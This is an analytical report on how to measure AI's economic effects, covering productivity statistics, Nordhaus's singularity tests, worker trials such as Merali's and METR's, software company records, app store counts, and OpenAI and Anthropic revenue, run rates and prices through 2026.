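The Bureau's latest figures for 2021 to 2025 are 2.1%, −1.5%, 2.0%, 3.2% and 2.3%. Their standard deviation, s, is 1.8 points. Much of this comes from 2022, an unusual year in which the economy was still recovering from the pandemic. Without 2022, s would be 0.55. Five years are too few to choose between these values, so the table also has a column for an intermediate value, 1.2.

| Acceleration | Years needed, s = 0.55 | s = 1.2 | s = 1.8 |
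|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 121 | 576 | 1,296 |
| 0.5 points | 5 | 23 | 52 |
| 1 point | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 points | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3 |

Acemoglu's forecast of less than 0.1 points a year belongs in the first row. National statistics could never confirm it. A 2-point acceleration would stand out within about three years, even if growth stayed as erratic as it was after the pandemic.

Real waits would be longer, because after n years there is still a 50% chance that random variation has kept the average below the threshold. An 80% chance of detecting the acceleration requires about twice as many years. The formula also treats the old growth rate as known, although it too is an average over a limited number of years. With s = 1.8, the twelve years from 2007 to 2019 leave an uncertainty of about one point either way. Measured only against those years, a one-point acceleration would never be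 clearly detectable, however long one waited.

AI's effect is also more likely to build up gradually than to arrive all at once. If AI adds 0.2 points to growth in the first year, 0.4 in the second and so on, then with s = 1.8 the average takes eleven years to cross the threshold, and by then AI is adding 2.2 points to annual growth.

The actual pickup since late 2019 is 0.7 points over almost seven years. The formula requires 12 years with s = 1.2 and 26 with s = 1.8. With s = 0.55 the pickup would already be clear, but that value isn't fair to use here because the average since 2019 includes 2022. The formula also assumes that years are independent, which is questionable. A jump in productivity during a recession often reverses in the recovery, which makes long averages steadier than the formula implies. Allowing for that, the pickup is suggestive but could still be luck. Even if it isn't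 luck, the calculation can't show whether AI was responsible.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, looked for signs of an economic singularity, which he defined as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year. In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", a 2015 paper published in revised form in 2021, he asked what we should see in ordinary statistics if rapid progress in computing were taking us there.

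His answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily computing can replace other inputs. If the output of computing grows 50% a year and makes up 2% of the economy, it contributes 1 point to growth. If computing can easily replace other inputs, people spend a larger share of their money on it as it gets cheaper. Once that share reaches 40%, computing contributes 20 points, and the singularity has arrived. If it can't easily replace them, its share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and progress in computing adds less and less to growth.

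Nordhaus therefore checked whether productivity and wages were growing faster, whether the prices of capital goods were falling faster, whether owners of capital were getting a larger share of income, and whether information technology made up a larger share of the capital stock. Most of the tests were negative. Those two shares were rising, but so slowly that the singularity would still be many decades away.

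The figures for 2026 allow a rough update:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | US evidence in 2026 | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | 2.2% a year since 2019, the same as since 1947 | No |
| Wages speed up | Real hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year | No |
| Capital goods get cheaper faster | Prices of memory chips and software rose | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Labour's share was 53.0%, the lowest since 1947 | Yes |
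| Information technology's share of capital rises | Data-centre investment climbed sharply | Probably |

The pattern is the one Nordhaus found, although AI has changed greatly since he wrote. The first test is good at ruling out a singularity that has already begun. If growth were 20% a year, productivity would be so far outside its normal range that a single quarter's figure would reveal it, even after a large revision. But the test gives very little warning. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economies whose growth eventually explodes look ordinary for decades.

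The two positive signs are weaker than they look. Labour's share of income had been falling since around 2000, long before generative AI, and economists also blame trade, weaker unions and the market power of large companies. Data-centre investment reflects investors' expectations of AI, which may be wrong.

The result of the price test could easily change. Carollo and colleagues attribute the rise in prices for data-centre goods to demand outgrowing manufacturing capacity. Once manufacturers have built enough new factories, chip prices could fall quickly again, and the test would turn positive even if AI models had not improved.

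## What trials and company records show about AI at work

National statistics can't separate AI's effect from everything else that changes in the same year. Studies of individual workers do this better, because researchers can compare similar work done with and without AI. These studies can also show where a gain disappears, such as when a programmer writes code twice as fast but the company doesn't sell any more software.

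### One set of tasks, thirteen models

Most trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, which shows whether AI helps but not whether better AI helps more. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025), an economist at Yale, tested both. Merali recruited more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts, mostly through a website for paid research participants. About 90% of applicants failed the screening, and almost four in five of those who passed had at least three years' experience. Merali then randomly assigned each person to one of thirteen AI models or to a control group without AI.

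The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Some were analytical, such as interpreting a statistical test. Others took several steps in other software, such as making a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced professionals graded it 5 or higher out of 7, so they had reason to work both quickly and well.

| | Without AI | With AI |
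|---|---|---|
| Base pay earned per minute | $0.69 | $1.24 |
| Average grade | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Pay per minute including bonuses | $0.73 | $1.79 |

These gains are large, but average pay per minute can exaggerate the time saved. Two people who finish a $15 task in 15 minutes each earn $1 a minute. If one instead takes 5 minutes and the other 25, they spend the same total time, but they earn $3 and $0.60 a minute, an average of $1.80. A few people who paste in the model's answer and finish early can therefore raise the average a lot.

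The more unusual result is that each year of later model release went with an 8% cut in task time, or about two minutes on a 25-minute task. Part of this may come from how Merali treated the control group, which counts as having a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If every model, old or new, saved 20% of the time, a line drawn from the control group at month zero to the AI users at later months would still slope downwards.

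Merali also estimated how much of the improvement came from training models with more computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing was associated with about 6% less task time. Since the computing used in training grew about sixfold a year, this would account for 56% of the annual gain, and better algorithms would account for the rest. But the computing estimate is very uncertain. Even if extra computing had no effect, chance would produce an estimate this large about three times in ten.

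AI helped much less with tasks that took several steps in other software:

| Effect of AI | Analytical tasks | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per minute including bonuses | +$1.58 | +$0.34 |
| Grade out of 7 | +0.82 | +0.27 |
| Fall in task time per year of model progress | 10.7% | 4.8% |

None of the three multi-step results is clearly different from zero. But participants could only exchange text with the models in a chat window, so a model could explain how to make the timeline but couldn't open the spreadsheet. The small gains are therefore evidence about chatbots and provide little evidence about AI agents that can operate software themselves.

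### Better models, but no better work

Merali also had the models do the analytical tasks alone, and the professionals graded the answers in the same way. People without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7. The weaker models scored about the same, while the best scored above 6. Yet people averaged about 4.3 whether they used the best models or the weakest, so they improved the weak models' answers but made the strong models' answers worse.

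Anyone who looked only at the finished work would have concluded that the newer models were no better in quality. Merali suggests that people stop once they reach a fixed standard. That is a little odd, because a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay, and many could have earned one by submitting the model's answer unchanged. They may not have recognised how good the answer was, or they may have been afraid to submit it, since work that showed signs of bot use could receive a grade of 0 or 1 and earn nothing.

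An employer who noticed this could tell staff to leave the model's answers alone, and quality would rise without any change in the model. So trials that pair people with AI can badly underestimate the model's capability. They are better evidence of what firms would gain from giving staff chatbots and changing nothing else.

### From a 26-minute task to the whole economy

Merali used these results to predict that AI would raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years:

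0.199 × 0.57 × 1.751 ≈ 0.20

The calculation uses three numbers: the share of tasks that AI can affect, labour's share of the cost of those tasks, and how much more productive AI makes the workers. For the third, Merali started from the 81% gain in base pay per minute and assumed that task time would keep falling by 8% a year. By the middle of the decade, workers with AI would be 175% more productive than workers without it.

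The calculation is wrong because the task formula Acemoglu used multiplies the affected share by the *cost saving*, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who is 175% more productive does the same job in 1/2.75, or 36%, of the time, so the saving is 64%. The formula then gives 0.199 × 0.57 × 0.64, or about 7%, the same as Aghion and Bunel's estimate. Even if the labour in these tasks became free, the formula would give only 11%.

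The 7% figure still depends on the assumptions that firms will use AI for every task it can affect and that results from short tasks will hold for projects that last days. It also extends a trend that Merali measured over only a few years of model releases.

### Programmers in someone else's code and in their own

Trials with programmers have given conflicting results. Google had 96 of its engineers do a complex programming task in the summer of 2024. Paradis, Grey and colleagues estimated in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

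*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and each listed improvements or repairs that their project needed. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI.

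The developers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was available. Economists METR consulted had predicted that the tasks would take 39% less time, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38% less.

Listing the tasks before the coin flip was important because, if researchers count finished pieces of work instead, programmers can seem more productive just by splitting one change into three. But these programmers had unusually little to gain from AI, because they knew their million-line projects very well and the projects had strict standards that are hard to explain to a model. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere.

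The 19% slowdown also wasn't a direct measure of capability, because it reflects the programmers' misplaced confidence in AI as well as the models' limits. The programmers could choose not to use AI. If they had known exactly when it would help, they would have used it only then, and having it available shouldn't have slowed them down much.

### Why METR's second trial was harder to run

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported results that pointed towards a speed-up, but not clearly:

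| Programmers | Change in task time with AI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 (16 people) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10 people) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47 people) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder.

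Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the programmer submits only the first eight tasks to a trial, even a perfectly run trial would measure a saving of only 10%.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tried to correct for the missing people and tasks. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in METR's data as a whole, but deliberately used assumptions that favoured a high figure.

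Some programmers also worked on something else while an AI agent handled a task, so they couldn't easily report how long that task had taken.

As AI improves, more people will refuse to give it up for an experiment, and an experiment without those people will underestimate AI by more. METR could assign each programmer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Programmers then couldn't hold back particular tasks, but the keenest users would be even less likely to join. METR could instead set the tasks itself, but they would be less like the programmers' real work. The refusals suggest that AI had become more useful, but they don't prove it, because the programmers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

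### Asking workers

Asking people how much AI helps them is much cheaper than measuring it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the typical answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the wording.

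A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days. But if the researcher would never have spent two days on the chart, AI has added a chart worth perhaps an hour of work rather than saved two days.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had published the work they did with AI, and METR was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

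The trend in the answers may be more useful than the level. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. If people exaggerate by the same proportion each year, the increase is real even though both figures are wrong. But respondents gave both answers in 2026, and someone impressed by today's AI may remember last year's as worse than it was.

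### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on people's memories or require anyone to work without AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and colleagues merge it into the product if they approve. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

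Pull requests per active developer at one company rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. It is harder to say how much of this increase was due to AI, because the company also changed in other ways. One analysis compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among that developer's colleagues over the same months.

| Method | Increase in pull requests |
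|---|---|
| Simple comparison of early 2025 with April 2026 | 109% |
| Main estimate, at the level of AI use in April 2026 | 46% |
| Comparison only with people who had not yet started using AI | 14% or 18% |

Neither of the lowest estimates is clearly different from zero, but both are probably too low. By early 2026 output was rising across the whole company, and these methods attribute none of that rise to AI, although AI may have caused much of it.

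Once the number of pull requests became a target, developers also had a reason to submit many small ones. He and colleagues found little sign of this, as the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, but the records don't show whether developers were clearing old problems or repairing faulty AI code.

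The gain was 44% in projects begun since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, which took place in large, mature projects. The company also had close to ideal conditions for AI. It didn't limit spending on AI tools, and by April 2026 the average developer used $856 worth of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, each month, or roughly $19 per pull request. Even a modest time saving would have covered that cost.

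The extra code then had to get through review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It coped mainly by letting AI check the code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so quality didn't obviously collapse, but subtler faults could take years to appear. He and his colleagues also didn't measure what the extra code was worth to customers, so the company might have doubled its pull requests without making its product much better.

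### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the programmer; and autonomous agents, which take a task and work on it alone.

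| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum of unrounded figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

The gain shrinks as the work gets closer to a release, which is a version of the software that the developer makes available to users. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, since people still have to review code and decide when a product is ready. Using only the data in the autocomplete column, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which is within the range that Jones and Tonetti used.

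The headline comparison of 180% more commits with 30% more releases is a little unfair. The 180% combines three generations of tools, but the 30% covers only two, because the method can't measure how autonomous agents affect releases. For the same two generations, commits rose by 145%, which is still much more than the 30% rise in releases.

Counting releases can also understate progress. A developer who publishes a new version every month may keep that schedule with AI but put twice as many features in each one. Releases were still rising gradually when the measurement ended, about 30 weeks after adoption.

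People may start using AI just as they begin a busy project, which would make AI look more effective than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who started using two non-AI tools. One had no lasting effect on commits, while the other, which may itself have made people more productive, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%. So busy periods probably explain only a small part of the 109% rise for interactive agents. For the most active quarter of developers, the rise was 62%, which may be a better guide to people who program for a living.

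Other evidence suggests a much smaller effect across all programmers. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) in the US but had raised code contributions by only 3.6%. Demirer and colleagues measured what happened after people adopted particular tools, including recent agents, so their figures can't be applied to everyone who writes code.

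### More apps, but not more downloads

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether the public was getting more software. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google's Android store, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed.

Total use of new apps did not increase. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. They concluded that the extra apps hadn't even given a few people something that suited them better.

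That conclusion is too strong. If the number of new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number that found an audience would still rise by a third, from 8,400 to 11,200. Total downloads are also a poor measure of whether software has improved, because people have limited time to spend on their phones, and a better calendar app mostly takes users from a worse one.

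App stores also leave out most of the software that businesses write for themselves. If AI lets an insurance company build a better claims system, that system won't appear in an app store. The figures are good evidence that lower programming costs haven't produced a surge in popular new apps, but weak evidence of how well AI can program.

### Better models or more practice?

If output rises after people start using AI, the models may have become more capable, or people may have learned to use the same models better.

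At the company He and colleagues studied, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers also tried to measure the effect of three Claude models released during the same months, in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. As a check, they repeated the analysis for August 2025, which they treated as a month without a release, and found an equally large effect. The check is imperfect because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 that month. But the company's use of AI was also rising steeply around each of the three releases, so the method couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of increased use.

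Demirer and colleagues had a better test, which looked only at people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Its effect on their commits fell after the initial enthusiasm, then levelled off while two successive Claude models were in use. The effect rose sharply once a third model, Opus 4.5, replaced them in November 2025. People who had taken up autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model stayed the same for months, showed no such rise.

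This suggests that better models caused most of the later gain. The evidence isn't conclusive, because directing an agent takes more learning than accepting a suggested line of code, and the sharp rise happened only once. But it shows that the effect of a new model can appear in work records within weeks, if researchers look at commits instead of waiting for finished products.

### Adoption, profits and jobs

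Surveys of firms cover far more of the economy but show much less about capability. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms that use AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. Carollo and colleagues note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The survey counts a firm once it starts using AI, so the share doesn't change if the firm later replaces its chatbot with an agent that does half of its bookkeeping.

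The consulting company McKinsey asks firms whether AI has affected their profits. In its 2026 survey 37% reported some effect, the same share as a year earlier, although many more large firms were expanding their use of AI agents. The question doesn't measure the size of the effect. If AI raised a firm's profits by 1% last year and 10% this year, the firm would answer yes both times. Competition may also force firms to pass the gain on to customers. If every accounting firm halves its costs and then its prices, clients benefit but the firms may earn no more than before.

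Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) tried to compare use with capability directly in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*. They matched about 790,000 work-related chatbot conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, and tested an AI agent on simulated versions of such tasks in nine occupations. Overall, the agent could do more than people were using AI for. The conversations covered at least three quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations. But the conversations came from a free service with older ChatGPT models, while the agent used a newer model, so some of the gap between use and capability is due to the difference between older and newer AI.

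Official registers give more reliable figures on pay and hours than surveys do. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' survey answers about chatbots to government records and found no measurable effect on earnings or hours. This is strong evidence that early chatbots didn't transform the Danish labour market, but weaker evidence about what the chatbots could do, because a salaried worker who finishes a report an hour early usually gets the same pay and works the same hours.

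Employment data are even harder to interpret. A Stanford study known as "Canaries", by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, follows young Americans in the jobs AI is most able to affect. In the August 2026 update, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs was 19% lower than among their peers. Carollo and colleagues also see some effect on early-career workers, but describe the overall labour-market effects as small and mixed.

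Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI caused. Many of the jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Employers may also have stopped hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case the gap reflects their forecasts rather than what AI can do now. Capable AI also doesn't always reduce employment. If programming becomes cheaper, companies may want so much more software that they hire more programmers.

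Comparing firms in the same industry would help show whether AI or interest rates reduced junior hiring. If AI is already doing junior programmers' work, firms that use it heavily should have cut junior hiring more than similar firms that barely use it, while still getting the work done. If interest rates are the cause, both kinds of firm should have cut junior hiring by about the same amount.

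## AI revenue, prices and financial markets as faster signals

AI companies know their sales long before anyone can measure how those sales affected productivity. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. So if an insurer uses Claude for more of its claims in March, Anthropic's revenue rises that month, even if the insurer needs another two years to reorganise and produce more.

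OpenAI's sales in autumn 2026 show how quickly revenue can react to a new model. They surged after GPT-6 came out in September. Its successor, GPT-6.2, had a lacklustre reception, and annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, according to unnamed sources cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The government won't publish its first GDP estimate for those months until the new year.

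But customers compare each model with its rivals, so a company can release a better one and still sell no more. The flat sales therefore don't show that AI stopped improving. Adding up several companies' revenue removes some of this effect. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% to $10 billion and Anthropic's by 47% to $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Their combined revenue rose from about $18 billion the previous quarter to $27 billion.

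### How companies calculate a run rate

AI companies usually announce a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic reportedly multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use by 13, then adds a month of subscription revenue multiplied by 12. Willison (2026) quotes this definition from a Reuters column that cites an unnamed person. OpenAI similarly combines its active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent use.

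Suppose a company earns $100 million from usage fees in 28 days and $50 million from a month of subscriptions. Multiplying the first figure by 13 and the second by 12 gives an annual run rate of $1.3 billion plus $0.6 billion, or $1.9 billion. If $10 million of the usage fees came from one customer's project, that project adds $130 million to the run rate, though the customer may never come back.

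The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable either. If a customer buys $100 worth of Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, gross accounting records $100 in revenue and a $20 cost, while net accounting records $80 in revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned in June that Anthropic's gross accounting inflates its headline figures relative to those of companies that report net revenue.

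### The figures since 2023

| | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion (company) | About $0.1 billion (company) |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion (company) | About $1 billion (company) |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion (company) | $9 billion (analysts) |
| May 2026 | | $47 billion (press and analysts) |
| End of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion (company) | |
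| End of November 2026 | $50 billion (unnamed sources) | |

Figures from unnamed sources can be far off. On 29 September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with the company's finances. About six weeks later, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said on the record that annualised revenue had been close to $50 billion at the end of September. The sources may have counted something else, such as signed contracts that customers had not yet begun to pay for.

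Better financial information is now available for Anthropic, because a company that sells shares to the US public must file its accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. An auditor must check the annual accounts, but not the quarterly ones.

| Period | Anthropic's booked revenue | Growth on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | |
| 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 times |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9 times |
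| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | 145% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

The annual figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The figures for the last two quarters come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, where the first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

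The accounts support Anthropic's May run rate of $47 billion, since four times its second-quarter revenue is $46 billion. They also show that a run rate can be very different from a year's sales. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but booked only half of that during the year, because most of the growth came late.

OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public until 2027, so no comparable accounts exist for it. Its third-quarter figure of $10 billion comes from a person familiar with a call to investors.

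### Tenfold revenue for 15 points of capability

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, observed in August 2026 that revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. As a formula:

revenue multiple = 10^(gain in ECI / 15)

Each extra point is associated with about 17% more revenue (a factor of 10^(1/15)), and 4.5 extra points with a doubling. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by 14 or 15 points a year, which implies that revenue grows by a factor of 8.6 to 10 annually.

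The relation fits Anthropic well, since Anthropic's revenue grew 9.4 times in 2024 and 11.9 times in 2025. It fits OpenAI badly, because OpenAI's run rate only tripled in 2024 and slightly more than tripled in 2025, or about 8% per ECI point if the index rose by 15 points a year. Their combined run rate grew about fourfold in 2025. Anyone who uses the relation to predict revenue therefore has to say whose revenue they mean, because a small company can grow tenfold by taking customers from a larger one while the market grows much more slowly.

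AI revenue can't keep rising with the ECI at the current pace for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If that grew tenfold a year, it would reach $108 trillion in three years. World GDP in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Revenue isn't the same as value added, but AI companies clearly can't take in almost as much as the world produces. Before about 2029, either the ECI has to rise more slowly or each point has to add less revenue.

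Higher capability may not have caused all of the growth. Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies also hired sales staff, rented far more computing power and became widely known. Almost anything that grew steadily over those years would correlate closely with the ECI. A better test would compare models released at the same time and check whether the company with the higher-scoring model gained more sales.

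Particular abilities may matter more to revenue than the average score. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) suggests that AI that uses ordinary computer programs quickly and reliably will lead to another jump in adoption, as chat and coding did earlier. In that case revenue could stay flat over ten ECI points and then jump within two. The essay also notes that if customers strongly prefer the best model, a small lead over rivals could bring a company most of the market's value. Revenue would then depend on the gap between companies, which the ECI of the best model doesn't measure. The essay mentions translating ECI points into revenue only as a hope for the future.

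### Price times quantity

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity, and the price of AI falls quickly. If the price of having a model review a contract drops from $10 to $2 and a law firm's bill stays the same, the model is reviewing five times as many contracts.

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary with the measure used. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress*, found a fall by a factor of only 5 to 10 per year. They attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, which is an estimate of efficiency rather than of what customers pay, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

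Part of the disagreement comes from using different units. Epoch AI compared prices per token (a short piece of text), while Gundlach and colleagues compared the cost of running a whole benchmark. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses five times as many tokens, the price of the task falls only by half.

The estimated rate of price decline also depends on which benchmark score is used. When a level of performance is new, only one expensive model reaches it, and the price drops steeply once competitors catch up. Later declines are usually slower, so an estimate based mostly on recent milestones will be higher. Developers may also train small, cheap models on material that resembles a popular benchmark, which makes the price of a good score fall faster than the price of work of the quality that score is supposed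 to indicate.

The table shows how much the quantity of AI work would have grown if each company's prices had fallen at the market rate.

| Yearly fall in the price of a fixed capability | OpenAI, October and November 2026 (revenue flat) | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 (revenue up 47%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | +20% | +93% |
| 5 times | +31% | +119% |
| 10 times | +47% | +161% |
| 50 times | +92% | +290% |

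So OpenAI's revenue may stay flat for two months while the work that customers give to its models grows by a fifth or more. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, since many customers don't buy a fixed capability. A programmer who moves to each new model may pay the same price every year for better work, and neither the price per token nor the bill would show the improvement.

Subscriptions make it even harder to separate price from quantity. According to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*, OpenAI's Dots agents used to be a $100 feature but now come with the $20 ChatGPT Plus plan. A Plus subscriber who starts using them gets much more from OpenAI for the same price. If someone on the $100 plan moves down to Plus, revenue falls by $80 a month even though that person uses the same agents.

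ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI has started to earn money from the rest through advertising, which recently reached an annualised $3 billion. Advertisers pay for people's attention, so advertising revenue is weaker evidence of capability than subscription revenue.

### Whose money is it?

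Revenue is a poor guide to the wider economy if it comes from a few customers. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. By 2026 five customers provided that share, so the company depends less on any one customer. About 250 customers now spend at least $10 million a year and 1,900 spend at least $1 million.

More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, spend at least $100,000 a year on Claude. Many of these companies pay a single engineer more than that, so the count shows that large firms find some use for AI but is only weak evidence of how much of their work it does.

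Some buyers are AI companies. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and according to Mint, these customers probably include other AI laboratories training models on Claude's answers. On nine-month revenue of $33.2 billion, that share would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Purchases by other laboratories are decent evidence of capability, because a laboratory has little reason to copy a weak model, but they aren't evidence that AI helps anyone outside the industry.

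AI revenue can also overstate the value of AI when customers are start-ups spending investors' money. Suppose a start-up raises $10 million, spends $5 million on Claude and sells its own product for $1 million. Anthropic books $5 million in revenue, but the start-up's customers have shown only that they value the product at $1 million or more. If investors stop funding the start-up, Anthropic loses most of that revenue unless the start-up's sales have grown enough to cover the spending, say to $8 million.

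These problems are too small to explain Anthropic's growth. Excluding the five largest customers, and another 7% for customers who broke the rules, leaves $22.6 billion of its nine-month revenue, still almost nine times its total revenue in the same months of 2025. Investor-funded start-ups could explain the rest only if they made up nearly all of Anthropic's smaller customers, which is hard to believe when so many of those customers are large, established companies.

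Suppliers that invest in their own customers distort revenue in a different way. When Anthropic went public, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares in a separate sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Several of them make chips or rent out computing power, and Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. If a chip maker invests $5 billion and Anthropic spends it on that company's chips, the chip maker's revenue rises by $5 billion but Anthropic's doesn't change. Such circular deals therefore make chip and cloud sales look stronger than they are, but they inflate an AI company's sales only if the investor also buys its models.

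### What share prices forecast

Share prices change within seconds, and they reflect what investors expect as well as what companies have already sold. On 4 December 2026, after the reports about OpenAI's flat sales, South Korea's main share index fell 5.2% and Japan's fell 2.7%. NDTV Profit lists the reports as one contributor to a wider fall in technology shares. Investors were reacting to revenue, so these falls aren't independent evidence about AI.

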